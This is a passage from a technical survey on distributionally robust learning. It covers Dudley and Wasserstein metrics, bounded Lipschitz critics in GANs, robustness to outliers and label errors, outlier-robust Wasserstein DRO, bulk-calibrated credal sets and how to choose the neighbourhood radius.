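subject to $|f(u)-f(v)|\le L\,d(u,v)$ and $|f(u)|\le M$ for all sample points $u$ and $v$, and $L+M\le1$. Any values that meet these conditions extend to a function on the whole space with the same slope and height, so the result is exact for the two samples. The difficulty is the number of pairs. Two samples of 1,000 points have almost two million.

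Schmidt and Düll replace the table of values with a neural network when they compute the flat metric. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and normalised weight matrices, which keep its slope at most 1. A penalty discourages heights above 1 at the data points. Training maximises the gap between the two averages, and the final gap is the estimate. This estimate can be too low or too high. It could never exceed the true distance if the network met both limits everywhere, but the height penalty is never fully effective.

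They measured the estimate's error on arrangements of point masses with known distances. For two distributions of equal mass, the case that matters in robust learning, the raw estimate was 6% too low in two dimensions and 17% too low in twenty. They then fitted a correction that depends on the dimension and the ratio of the masses. In a separate two-dimensional test, the correction reduced the mean absolute error from 6.7% to 4.4%. Individual errors still reached 15%, mainly when the optimal plan was to move the mass that was close enough and to delete and recreate the rest.

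They also tested the method on images from DOTmark, a benchmark for optimal transport, treating each image as a distribution of brightness and measuring its distance from a single bright pixel. The median error was about 4% for smooth densities and random textures and 6% for geometric shapes. From about 20 dimensions, the method requires a lot of computation because it needs more data points.

The same network could estimate the Dudley metric if it were trained with a slope limit of $L$ and a height limit of $1-L$, repeating this for several values of $L$ to find the largest gap. This estimate would be adequate for monitoring data, but a certificate requires an upper bound on the distance. For paired clean and altered records, the average of $2d/(2+d)$ over the pairs, where $d$ is the distance between the two records in a pair, gives an upper bound without training.

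## Bounded Lipschitz critics in generative adversarial networks

Schmidt and Düll's network estimates a distance by learning the test function with the largest gap. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a network of this kind, the critic, against a second network, the generator. The generator $g$ turns random noise $z$ into artificial data, such as images. The critic learns to give real data higher scores on average than generated data, and the generator learns to close the gap:

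$$\min_g\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_z[f(g(z))]\big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the class of permitted critics. If $P_g$ is the distribution of the generated data, the supremum is the IPM $d_{\mathcal C}(P,P_g)$, so the class of critics determines which distance the generator minimises. Critics with slope at most 1 give the Wasserstein GAN, and critics from the Dudley class give the Dudley GAN.

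### The Dudley GAN

The original Wasserstein GAN limits the critic's slope by weight clipping, which moves any weight outside a small interval to the nearest end of it. Abbasnejad, Shi and van den Hengel (2018) argue in *Deep Lipschitz networks and Dudley GANs* that clipping severely limits the critic's capacity and makes training slow. For example, clipping alone guarantees that a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a slope of at most 1 only if it keeps every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. The layer then reaches slope 1 only if all its outputs are the same sum of inputs, up to sign, and a layer that passes each input to its own output has a slope of just 0.01.

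Abbasnejad and colleagues developed building blocks for networks that satisfy a Lipschitz condition and keep more capacity, and used them to build a GAN based on the Dudley metric. They report that it beat the best GANs of the time in convergence and sample quality. They also link it to empirical risk minimisation and use that link to analyse generalisation. These results concern sample quality, not robustness to changed data. The paper's publication status is unclear. Monash University lists it among the ICLR 2018 conference papers, but *Nonparametric Density Estimation & Convergence Rates for GANs under Besov IPM Losses* (2019) cites it only as a manuscript on OpenReview, which shows submissions whether or not the conference accepts them.

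Bounding a critic is easy once its slope is under control. If the slope is at most $L$, clipping the score $a$ to the range from $-M$ to $M$, with $M=1-L$, puts the critic in the Dudley class. Two ReLU units do this exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+M)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-M)-M.$$

(Huang and colleagues use the same formula to bound a generator's output.) The drawback is that the clipped critic is flat wherever it reaches the limit, so a generated point in a flat region gives the generator no gradient. A few generated images far from all the real ones could therefore persist, and the Dudley metric would depend only on their share of the generated images, not on their distance from the real ones.

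A limit on height cannot replace the limit on slope. *Lipschitz Constrained GANs via Boundedness and Continuity* (2018) considers continuous critics with height at most $m$ and a finite derivative wherever one exists, and claims that their largest gap is $k$ times the Wasserstein distance for some $k$. But finite derivatives can be arbitrarily large. For two point masses at different places on a line, such a critic can rise from $-m$ to $m$ however close they are, so the largest gap is always $2m$. The claim therefore holds only if $k$ depends on the pair of distributions, and the gap then behaves like total variation.

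### Robustness to shifted data

Husain's third theorem asks how much worse the objective can get if the real data change from $P$ to some $Q$ while the generator stays the same. It covers f-GANs, a family with the objective

$$V(Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal C}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\phi^*(h)]\big\},$$

where $\phi^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines a φ-divergence. With $\phi^*(y)=y$, this is the IPM objective above. If the adversary's neighbourhood uses the test class $\mathcal F$, then

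$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}V(Q)\;\le\;V(P)+\varepsilon\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal C}\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h).$$

For a fixed critic $h$, moving from $P$ to $Q$ raises the first average by at most $\varepsilon\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ and leaves the second unchanged. Taking the largest value over all critics gives the result. The proof uses only the basic inequality, so the gaps in Husain's first theorem do not affect this one.

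The added term does not depend on the generator, so minimising the bound selects the same generator as ordinary GAN training. The only way to reduce the term is to restrict the critics.

When the critics and the adversary use the same class, $\Theta$ is at most 1 and the added term is $\varepsilon$. For an IPM objective, the resulting bound is the triangle inequality. Suppose all the real data are at 0, all the generated data are at 1, and both the critics and the adversary use the Dudley class. The objective is then $2/3$, and the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 0.767. The adversary can raise the objective only to 0.712, by shifting all the real data about 0.105 away from the generated data.

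With different classes, the added term can be much larger. The table gives its size per unit of $\varepsilon$ for images of MNIST size, where no two inputs are more than 28 apart. These values follow from the theorem after subtracting the best constant from each critic.

| Critics | Dudley adversary | Wasserstein-1 adversary | Total variation adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dudley class | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
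| Slope at most 1 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Height at most 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

Dudley critics give a bound of at most $\varepsilon$ against each of the three adversaries. A Wasserstein GAN has this bound only against a Wasserstein adversary. On unbounded data, the values 15 and 14 also become infinite.

Husain describes a trade-off between discrimination and robustness. More powerful critics separate two distributions better, but if the same class of critics defines the adversary's neighbourhood, that neighbourhood shrinks. Suppose the critics take values between $-1$ and $1$ and have slope at most $K$, and the real and generated data are two points 0.1 apart. With $K=1$, the largest difference between a critic's values at the two points is 0.1, and a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary shift all the real data by 0.1. With $K=20$, the largest difference is 2, but the same radius allows a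 shift of only 0.005.

Relative to the size of the gap, steep critics are not always more sensitive than gentle ones. A shift of 0.1 can add as much as the whole gap for both kinds of critic. Moving 1% of the real data far away can add at most 0.02 in both cases, which is 20% of the gap for the gentle critics and 1% for the steep ones. The trade-off therefore concerns the absolute size of the added term.

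### Does a critic keep its sign?

A trained critic could also serve as a detector that gives the real distribution $P_+$ a positive average score and the generated distribution $P_-$ a negative one. As explained above, training with the penalty $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ does not guarantee that the critic keeps these signs under every shift of size $\varepsilon$, contrary to Husain's conclusion. His equations show only that such a shift moves each average score by at most $\varepsilon\Theta(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the trained critic. Both signs are therefore guaranteed only if the two averages differ by more than $2\varepsilon\Theta(h^*)$, but they differ by only $\varepsilon\Theta(h^*)$ when the critic exactly minimises the penalised objective.

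A critic with a fixed size limit does better. Let $f$ be the best test function in $\mathcal F$, and let $D=d_{\mathcal F}(P_+,P_-)$ be the difference between its averages under $P_+$ and $P_-$. If the threshold is halfway between these averages, the score, $f$ minus the threshold, averages $D/2$ under $P_+$ and $-D/2$ under $P_-$. A shift of size $\varepsilon$ moves each average by at most $\varepsilon$, so both keep their signs if $\varepsilon<D/2$. No critic can guarantee this at $\varepsilon=D/2$, because an equal mixture of $P_+$ and $P_-$ is at distance $D/2$ from each, and its average score cannot be both positive and negative.

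A squared penalty $c\,\Theta(h)^2$ gives the same guarantee, because the best critic is then a multiple of $f$ with size $D/(2c)$. Some GANs use squared penalties, including one on the critic's gradient that Husain mentions.

For two point masses 2 apart, the Dudley distance $D$ is 1 and the best critic has average scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The signs of these averages stay the same under any shift smaller than 0.5 in Dudley distance. However, the generator is trained to reduce $D$. Once $D$ between the real and generated data falls to 0.1, the signs are guaranteed only for shifts smaller than 0.05, so the critic from a successful GAN is a poor robust detector.

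### Learning a distribution from a sample

The remaining theory concerns how close the generated data come to the true distribution $P^*$ when the GAN sees only $n$ examples from it. A small gap in training does not guarantee that they are close. *Non-Asymptotic Error Bounds for Bidirectional GANs* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that two distributions can be close for a class of network critics and still far apart in the Dudley metric. Linear critics, for example, compare only the means.

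Huang and colleagues handle this by splitting the error. Let $\mathcal F$ be the test class of the metric in the guarantee, and suppose that every function in it is within $\eta$ of some critic, at every point. Replacing a test function with the nearest critic changes its gap by at most $2\eta$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P_g)\;\le\;e_{\text{opt}}+2\eta+\inf_{g'}d_{\mathcal C}(P,P_{g'})+d_{\mathcal F}(P^*,P).$$

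The four terms are the optimization error of the training algorithm, the error from approximating the test class with the critics, the smallest distance to the sample that any generator can achieve, and the sampling error. Huang and colleagues use test functions whose absolute value and Lipschitz constant are at most 1, which gives the flat metric.

For data in a $d$-dimensional unit cube with $d\ge3$, they prove that suitable networks reduce the expected error, apart from $e_{\text{opt}}$, to order $n^{-1/d}$. In these networks, the generator's squared width times its depth is of order $n$, and the critic's width times its depth is of order $\sqrt n\log^2n$. If the generator also trains on a finite number of noise samples, their theorem requires more than $n^2$ of them, which is over 3.6 billion for the 60,000 images of MNIST, even without the logarithmic factors.

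The rate is slow in high dimensions, because halving $n^{-1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as many examples. If the data lie on a set of lower dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the rate, with an extra logarithmic factor. With the intrinsic dimension of 26 mentioned above for CIFAR-10, halving the rate still takes about 67 million times as many examples.

A generator can achieve this rate by nearly copying the training set. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) notes that, in the Wasserstein distance, the empirical distribution converges to the true distribution at the same rate. The theorems therefore guarantee that a GAN does about as well as sampling from its training examples, but not that it produces anything new.

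### How steep the critic may be

For the Dudley metric and networks of fixed depth, the proof by Huang and colleagues allows critics to be steeper than the test functions, with slopes up to a limit $K$ of order $n\log^2n$. The critics must approximate every test function closely at every point, but a network can do this and still change steeply over short distances. The slope must still be limited because, even when the Wasserstein distance between the generated data and the sample is small, a critic of slope $K$ can have averages on the two that differ by $K$ times that distance.

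With 60,000 examples, and ignoring constants, $K$ is about 7 million, which makes Husain's third theorem almost useless for the training objective. Against a Dudley adversary, critics with height 1 and slope $K$ can add as much as $\varepsilon(1+K)$, but the objective can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only for $\varepsilon$ below about $3\times10^{-7}$. A finished generator with a small flat distance from $P^*$ is more robust. Its flat distance from any shifted $Q$ is larger by at most the flat distance between $P^*$ and $Q$, however steep the critics were in training.

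Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the slope limit may be hard to enforce in practice. They do not analyze GANs that use penalties instead, and leave that to future work.

### Data without a fixed range

Liu, Yang and colleagues extend the theory to data and noise with no fixed range, as long as extreme values are rare enough. They study the bidirectional GAN, which also trains an encoder $e$ to turn data back into noise. The critic compares pairs $(g(z),z)$ with pairs $(x,e(x))$, so it checks both directions at once. With $k$-dimensional noise and test functions of bounded height and slope at most 1, the expected distance between the two distributions of pairs is at most of order

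$$\sqrt d\;n^{-1/(d+k)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The constant does not depend on $d$, whereas in some earlier analyses the factor in front could grow exponentially with the dimension. For raw images this is still too large to be useful. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 images, the expression is about 28 before the constant, although the flat metric never exceeds 2.

For unbounded data, Liu, Yang and colleagues' proof requires bounded test functions. Functions with slope at most 1 can grow without limit, so the error in approximating them with the critics is infinite, and the result in this case covers only the Dudley metric. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* avoids this restriction for ordinary GANs when the tails of the data shrink exponentially. It confines the generator's output to a box whose sides grow like $\log n$ and lets the bound on the critic's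 absolute value grow at the same rate. The error in Wasserstein-1 is then again of order $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$. Under the Dudley metric, the bound on the critic can stay fixed as the sample grows.

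## Outliers, label errors and unbounded losses

Since a few very distant outliers barely change the Dudley distance, a Dudley neighbourhood gives a useful guarantee only if the loss is bounded.

### Contamination inside the neighbourhood

In Huber contamination, introduced by Peter Huber in 1964, a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution $R$ and the rest from $P$, so the data follow $Q=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha R$. The Dudley distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most $2\alpha$, because the test functions never exceed 1 in absolute value. A neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ therefore contains every contamination with $\alpha\le\varepsilon/2$, wherever $R$ puts its mass. If the loss is unbounded above, $R$ can be concentrated at points with arbitrarily high loss, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius.

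Let $h(x)=|x|$, let $P$ put all its mass at 0, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. If we move 5% of the mass to a point $t$, the new distribution stays inside the Dudley neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ for every $t$. Its average loss is $0.05|t|$, which is 50 for $t=1{,}000$. The average loss never exceeds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)=0.1$ over the Wasserstein-1 neighbourhood of the same radius.

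The Wasserstein bound is finite only because $|x|$ has a finite slope. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) points out that the Wasserstein-1 worst case is also infinite for losses that grow faster than linearly. With the squared loss $x^2$, for example, the adversary can use a transport budget of 0.1 to move a share $0.1/t$ of the mass to $t$. This gives an average loss of $0.1t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases.

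MMD neighbourhoods have the same weakness when the kernel is bounded. Contamination changes the mean embedding by $\alpha(\mu_R-\mu_P)$, so the MMD between $P$ and $Q$ is $\alpha$ times the MMD between $P$ and $R$. For a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between $P$ and $R$ is at most $\sqrt2$, so a neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every contamination with $\alpha\le\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. An unbounded kernel may not help. For example, the kernel $xy$ compares only means, and moving equal shares of the mass to $-t$ and $t$ leaves the mean at 0 while the average of $|x|$ grows without limit as $t$ increases.

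Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, note that existing methods avoid infinite worst cases by assuming bounded data or by restricting the class of functions, as kernel methods do. In the Gaussian function space, $|f(x)|\le\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ for every $x$, so every loss with a finite norm is bounded. The targeted metrics of Fang and colleagues avoid infinite worst cases by making the distance rise whenever an outlier raises a candidate's average loss.

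### Clipping and moment conditions

Clipping the loss at $M$ makes the Dudley worst case finite. The clipped loss $\min\{|x|,M\}$ has spread $M$ and slope 1, so its average rises by at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac M2+1\Big).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.15 for $M=1$, 0.6 for $M=10$ and 5.1 for $M=100$. These bounds are exact when all the data are at 0. For $M=10$, the adversary attains the bound by moving 6% of the mass to 10.

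The guarantee covers only the clipped loss, however, and the adversary can still make the original loss arbitrarily large. To bound the original loss as well, one has to assume something about the tails of $Q$. Suppose $h$ is nonnegative and its average square under $Q$ is at most $s^2$. Since $h$ never exceeds $\min\{h,M\}+h^2/(4M)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\min\{h,M\}]+\varepsilon\Big(\frac M2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)\Big)+\frac{s^2}{4M}.$$

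A higher clipping level makes the $M/2$ term larger and the last term smaller. Their sum is smallest at $M=s/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where it equals $s\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. In the example with $s=1$, the bound on the average of $|x|$ is 0.32. An adversary who respects the moment condition can make this average at least 0.28 by moving 7.8% of the mass to 3.58.

The same inequality applies when the outliers are in the training data, with $P$ the contaminated distribution, $Q$ the clean one, and $\varepsilon=2\alpha$. The clipped average limits what each outlier contributes to $M$. Not knowing which records are outliers adds an error of order $s\sqrt\alpha$, so 1% contamination can add about $0.1s$ rather than $0.01s$.

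### A small shift with a few outliers

Real data can have both kinds of damage at once. Suppose every record may shift by up to 0.05, and 1% of them may also move by 100. Let the loss be the ramp with spread 1 and slope 1. The table gives certificates for the rise in the average loss.

| Method | Radius | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Dudley, average of $2d/(2+d)$ over the records | 0.068 | 0.10 |
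| Dudley, smallest radius that covers the damage | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Separate limits on shift and outliers | 0.05 and 1% | 0.06 |

The Wasserstein certificate is larger than the whole spread of the loss, and nearly all of its radius comes from the 1% of records that move by 100. As in the earlier example of a shift with a few outliers, the smallest Dudley radius that suffices is the same as if every record had moved by 0.05.

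The last row bounds the two kinds of damage directly. The loss can rise by at most 0.05 on each of the 99% of records that shift, and by at most 1 on each of the rest, so the average loss rises by at most $0.0495+0.01\approx0.06$. If all the data start at 0, the average loss does rise by this amount.

The excess over 0.06 comes from covering both threats with a single radius. A Dudley neighbourhood of radius 0.049 also allows 7.3% of the mass to move from 0 to 1, which produces the rise of 0.073 but is possible under neither threat. As with pointwise attacks, the Dudley certificate is never tighter than the direct one. If $a$ in the metric's transport form is the fraction of $\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ that comes from $\mathrm{osc}(h)/2$, a move of length $d$ contributes exactly $\min\{\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,d,\;\mathrm{osc}(h)\}$ to the certificate, which is the direct bound for one record.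 Other values of $a$ can only raise the total.

Someone who knows both the size of the shift and the share of outliers should therefore use the two quantities separately. The Dudley radius is useful when only a distance between distributions is known, or when the adversary may trade a larger shift for fewer outliers, or the reverse.

### Label errors

Wasserstein balls of finite radius often exclude label errors too. If a formulation treats labels as fixed, relabelling a single record puts the data at an infinite Wasserstein distance from $P$. Under the Dudley metric, relabelling a share $\alpha$ of the data moves it by at most $2\alpha$, the same bound as for any other contamination of that size.

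Suppose 2% of the labels may be wrong and the loss has a spread of 2 and a slope of 3 in the inputs. Label errors can then raise the average loss by at most $0.02\times2=0.04$. The certificates depend on how much a change of label adds to the distance between the inputs.

| Distance between labels | Wasserstein-1 certificate | Dudley certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.157 |
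| Infinite | Infinite | 0.16 |

With a label distance of 2/3, which is the spread divided by the slope, both metrics give the direct bound. This supports using a finite label distance, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prefer, but the right value depends on the model's loss, which changes during training. The Dudley certificate is less sensitive to the label distance. When that distance is infinite, the certificate is four times the direct bound, because a radius of 0.04 also lets the adversary shift all the inputs by about 0.04.

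If the errors are in the training labels, the correctly labelled distribution lies within $2\alpha$ of the data, so the certificate bounds the loss on correct labels. But the model still trains on the wrong labels, and the penalty does not identify them.

### Pessimism about contaminated data

According to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that make good decisions despite outliers in the data. DRO as practised today can instead make decisions more sensitive to outliers, because its adversary shifts weight toward points with high losses, including outliers.

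Suppose nine readings are 0 and one, a recording error, is 100. The number that minimises the average squared error is the mean, 10. If an adversary deletes one reading to make this minimum error as high as possible, it deletes a 0, and the mean rises to 11.1. If the learner instead deletes one reading to make the error as low as possible, it deletes the 100, and the mean falls to 0.

Kuhn and colleagues note that this optimistic version of DRO, which uses the best distribution in the neighbourhood, recovers many estimators from robust statistics. A learner who expects both outliers in the training data and a later shift needs to be optimistic about the outliers and pessimistic about the shift, and a single worst case over one neighbourhood cannot do both.

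### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, limit the two kinds of damage separately. In their model, the clean distribution first shifts by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$, and then a share $\alpha$ of the result is replaced with anything. The learner sees only the damaged data but wants a low loss on the clean distribution.

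Their distance ignores the share $\alpha$ of the mass that contributes most to the transport cost and measures the rest with a Wasserstein distance. For the data with a shift of 0.05 and 1% outliers, it is 0.0495 at $\alpha=0.01$, compared with 1.05 for ordinary Wasserstein-1. A neighbourhood defined by this distance alone would again include distributions with arbitrarily distant outliers, so they also require the candidate distributions to satisfy a moment condition, in the main case a variance of at most 1 in every direction.

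With Wasserstein-1, the chosen model's average loss on clean data then exceeds that of the best model by at most a constant times

$$\mathrm{Lip}(h_*)\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\alpha}\big),$$

where $h_*$ is the best model's loss and $d$ is the dimension of the data. Only the best model has to have a small slope. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO has no such bound, and in simple regression problems outliers can make its excess loss arbitrarily large.

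The square root arises because genuine data can look like outliers. In one dimension, a group containing 1% of the data can lie 10 units from the mean while adding only about 1 to the variance. Removing the group shifts the mean by about $0.1=\sqrt{0.01}$, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether the group is genuine. In $d$ dimensions, a group spread over all directions can be $\sqrt d$ times as far away. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor for general Lipschitz losses. If the best model's loss depends on only $k$ linear features of the data, $k$ replaces $d$. If the data's tails are as thin as a normal distribution's, the contamination term falls to $\alpha\sqrt{d+\log(1/\alpha)}$, which at $d=10$ and $\alpha=0.01$ is 0.04 instead of 0.32, ignoring constants.

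To compute the worst case, they first find a rough centre $z_0$ with a trimmed mean in each coordinate. Each record $Z$ then receives the score

$$\sup_z\big\{h(z)-\lambda_1\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2-\lambda_2\lVert z-Z\rVert\big\},$$

and the objective averages the scores after dropping the lowest share $\alpha$. It also adds $\lambda_1$ times the limit on the second moment and $\lambda_2$ times the radius, and minimises over both multipliers. Dropping the lowest scores looks wrong for a method that should discard outliers, but for a very distant record every candidate $z$ is far from either $z_0$ or $Z$. Its score is therefore very low when both multipliers are positive, and the record is among those dropped. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, the whole calculation becomes a finite convex programme.

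They tested this on linear regression with absolute error, 10 dimensions and 10 to 100 records. They shifted all the labels by 0.1 and, in a random 10% of the records, also multiplied the features by 8 and the original labels by −64. They designed this corruption so that the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as the multipliers increase. Over 20 runs, the excess loss of their method was low when it assumed a contamination share of at least the true 10%, including when it assumed 20%. They measured the loss on the clean version of the training sample, so the experiment tests resistance to outliers but not generalisation.

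Overestimating the damage is safe but weakens the guarantee. To match the best bound efficiently, the learner needs to know the size of the shift and either the share of outliers or the limit on the variance, up to constant factors.

### Separating training outliers from later shifts

Li and colleagues object to including training outliers in the neighbourhood, because this treats them much like outliers in the test data. They propose two checks for any method that handles both outliers and distribution shift: it should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. Many earlier formulations fail at least one of these checks.

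In their own model, an adversary inspects the clean training sample and replaces a share $\alpha$ of it. The learner aims to minimise the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein-1 neighbourhood of the clean distribution. The contamination happens before training and the shift afterwards, whereas in the model of Nietert and colleagues both happen before training.

The method covers linear models whose loss is convex and has slope at most $\zeta$ in the prediction. For these, the worst-case risk is the clean average loss plus a norm penalty on the weights $w$, so the only remaining problem is to minimise this sum using contaminated data. A convex loss is the maximum of its tangent lines, which gives

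$$\min_w\max_\beta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\{\beta_i\,\langle w,x_i\rangle-\ell_{y_i}^*(\beta_i)\big\}+\psi(w).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the slope of the tangent line for record $i$, $\ell^*$ is the convex conjugate of the loss, and $\psi$ is the norm penalty. The weights meet the data only through the average of the vectors $\beta_ix_i$. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

- It updates the slopes $\beta_i$ using the raw records, including the contaminated ones.
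- It updates the weights using a robust estimate of the average vector, which limits the influence of extreme records.

If the clean features have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the objective is within a constant times $\lVert w_*\rVert\sigma\zeta\sqrt\alpha$ of its optimum with high probability, where $w_*$ are the best weights. The dimension $d$ affects only the required sample size, which is of order $d/\alpha$ up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$ features and contamination $\alpha = 1\%$, that is about 10,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the error is of order 0.1 when the other factors are 1.

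This is consistent with the lower bound of Nietert and colleagues, which concerns general Lipschitz losses. Their refined bound for a single linear feature also has a contamination term of order $\sqrt\alpha$, but it includes a sampling error that in general shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, so Li and colleagues have the stronger guarantee for linear models. No comparable result covers neural networks. The statistically robust Wasserstein method described earlier does train them, but it uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure replacement.

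### Bulk-calibrated credal sets

Chen and colleagues study outliers that appear only after training. A credal set, a term from the theory of imprecise probability, is a closed convex set of plausible distributions. Theirs contains every contamination of $P$ with share $\alpha$, for which the worst-case risk is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\alpha\,\sup_z h(z).$$

They compare this adversary, who adds bad records, with one who deletes the records with the lowest loss. A total variation neighbourhood of radius $2\alpha$ allows both. For example, suppose the losses are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, the highest possible loss is 100, and $\alpha=0.1$. The ordinary average is 5.5. Deletion raises it to 6, addition to 14.95, and both together to 15.4. If the loss is unbounded, deletion still gives a finite result but addition does not.

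To keep the result finite, they confine the added records to a bounded region, the bulk, which they learn from the data as follows:

1. They fit a score on part of the data, such as the distance from the mean scaled by the covariance.
2. They sort the scores of $m$ further records and choose a threshold that leaves a share $\gamma-r$ of them outside, where $r=\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$.
3. They train on the objective above with the average and the maximum both taken over the bulk.

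With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bulk contains at least $1-\gamma$ of the clean distribution. This guarantee requires $\gamma\ge r$, so a certificate with $\gamma=\delta=0.05$ needs at least 738 records in step 2.

For standard normal data, the loss $|x|$ and $m=1{,}000$, the bulk runs from roughly −2.69 to 2.69. With $\alpha=0.1$, the objective is about 0.97, compared with an ordinary average of 0.80. Clipping the loss at 2.69 would give the same maximum, but the certificate of Chen and colleagues also accounts for losses outside the bulk, through a moment of the loss in deployment. With the second moment, this extra term is 0.21 times the root-mean-square loss if all the outliers fall inside the bulk and 0.38 times if they all fall outside. Training does not minimise this term, and its size is unknown without deployment data.

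One of their three experiments was a newsvendor problem with five products and heavy-tailed demand. They trained on clean data and added demand spikes to 0%, 10% or 20% of the test data. Their method had the best trade-off between average cost and variance under contamination. Without contamination, it was too cautious at large $\alpha$, although its best setting was similar to the best competitors. Their method took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 23.5 for the method of Nietert and colleagues. That method targets outliers in the training data, so this is a weak test of its intended use.

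The house-price experiment trained linear models on the eastern half of a Californian dataset and tested them on the westernmost fifth. Errors are in tens of thousands of dollars, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Average of the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-calibrated | 10.7 | 23.9 |
| Wasserstein | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary training | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| Ridge regression | 13.2 | 27.7 |

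The new method averages over a fitted probability model instead of the raw sample, so these figures alone do not show how much of the gain comes from guarding against contamination.

The third task was to classify online comments. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity group and label. They combined their method with GroupDRO, which trains against the worst mixture of groups.

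| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-calibrated GroupDRO | 82.8 | 51.6 |
| GroupDRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| GroupDRO on the bulk only | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 2.2 |

Removing the data outside the bulk did not help by itself, so the gain over GroupDRO comes from the contamination term. Here the implementation replaces the maximum over the bulk with a smooth approximation.

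In all three experiments the contamination share $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter, because the training data contain no information about outliers that first appear in deployment. For the house prices, Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation between geographic blocks within the eastern half. This helps only to the extent that differences within the east resemble the difference between east and west.

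## How large the neighbourhood must be

Every worst-case guarantee depends on a radius, which may have to cover both sampling error and later changes in the distribution. Sampling error is the distance between the training sample and the distribution that produced it, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The distance created by a later change, such as an attack or a move to another hospital, does not shrink, because collecting more records from the first hospital does not make its patients more like those at the second. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) distinguish a shrinking radius, which protects against overfitting, from a fixed one, which suits adversarial training.

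Let $P$ be the empirical distribution of the training sample and $P^*$ the distribution that produced it. If $P$ is within $\varepsilon_n$ of $P^*$ and the deployment distribution is within $s$ of $P^*$, then the deployment distribution is within $\varepsilon_n+s$ of $P$ by the triangle inequality. The formulas in earlier sections give $s$ from the size of an attack or the share of bad records, while $\varepsilon_n$ depends on how fast $P$ converges to $P^*$ as the sample grows.

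### How fast a sample approaches its source

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, choose the radius so that the ball around the sample contains $P^*$ with a set confidence, say 95%. The worst-case risk then bounds the expected loss on new data, with the same confidence, for every model at once, including one selected in training for doing well on this sample.

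The table gives the order of the distance between $n$ independent records and their source in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Metric | Order of the distance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | $n^{-1/\max\{2,d\}}$ | Bounded data, or thin enough tails |
| Dudley | $n^{-1/\max\{2,d\}}$ | Bounded data |
| MMD | $n^{-1/2}$ | Bounded kernel |
| Total variation | Stays at 2 | Continuous source |

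The usual high-confidence bound for Wasserstein-1 assumes the data distribution has very thin tails. As Fang and colleagues point out, it requires $\exp(\lVert z\rVert^r)$ to have a finite mean for some $r>1$, which excludes even the exponential distribution.

On bounded data, the Dudley distance lies between $W_1/(1+D/2)$ and $W_1$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two points, so the Dudley rate follows from the Wasserstein rate.

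For MMD, the mean embedding of the sample is an average of $n$ independent functions. With a Gaussian kernel each has norm 1, and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,P^*)\big]=\frac1n\Big(1-\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\Big)\le\frac1n,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P^*$. The dimension does not appear, and the data need no finite moments.

### 10,000 records in 2, 10 and 100 dimensions

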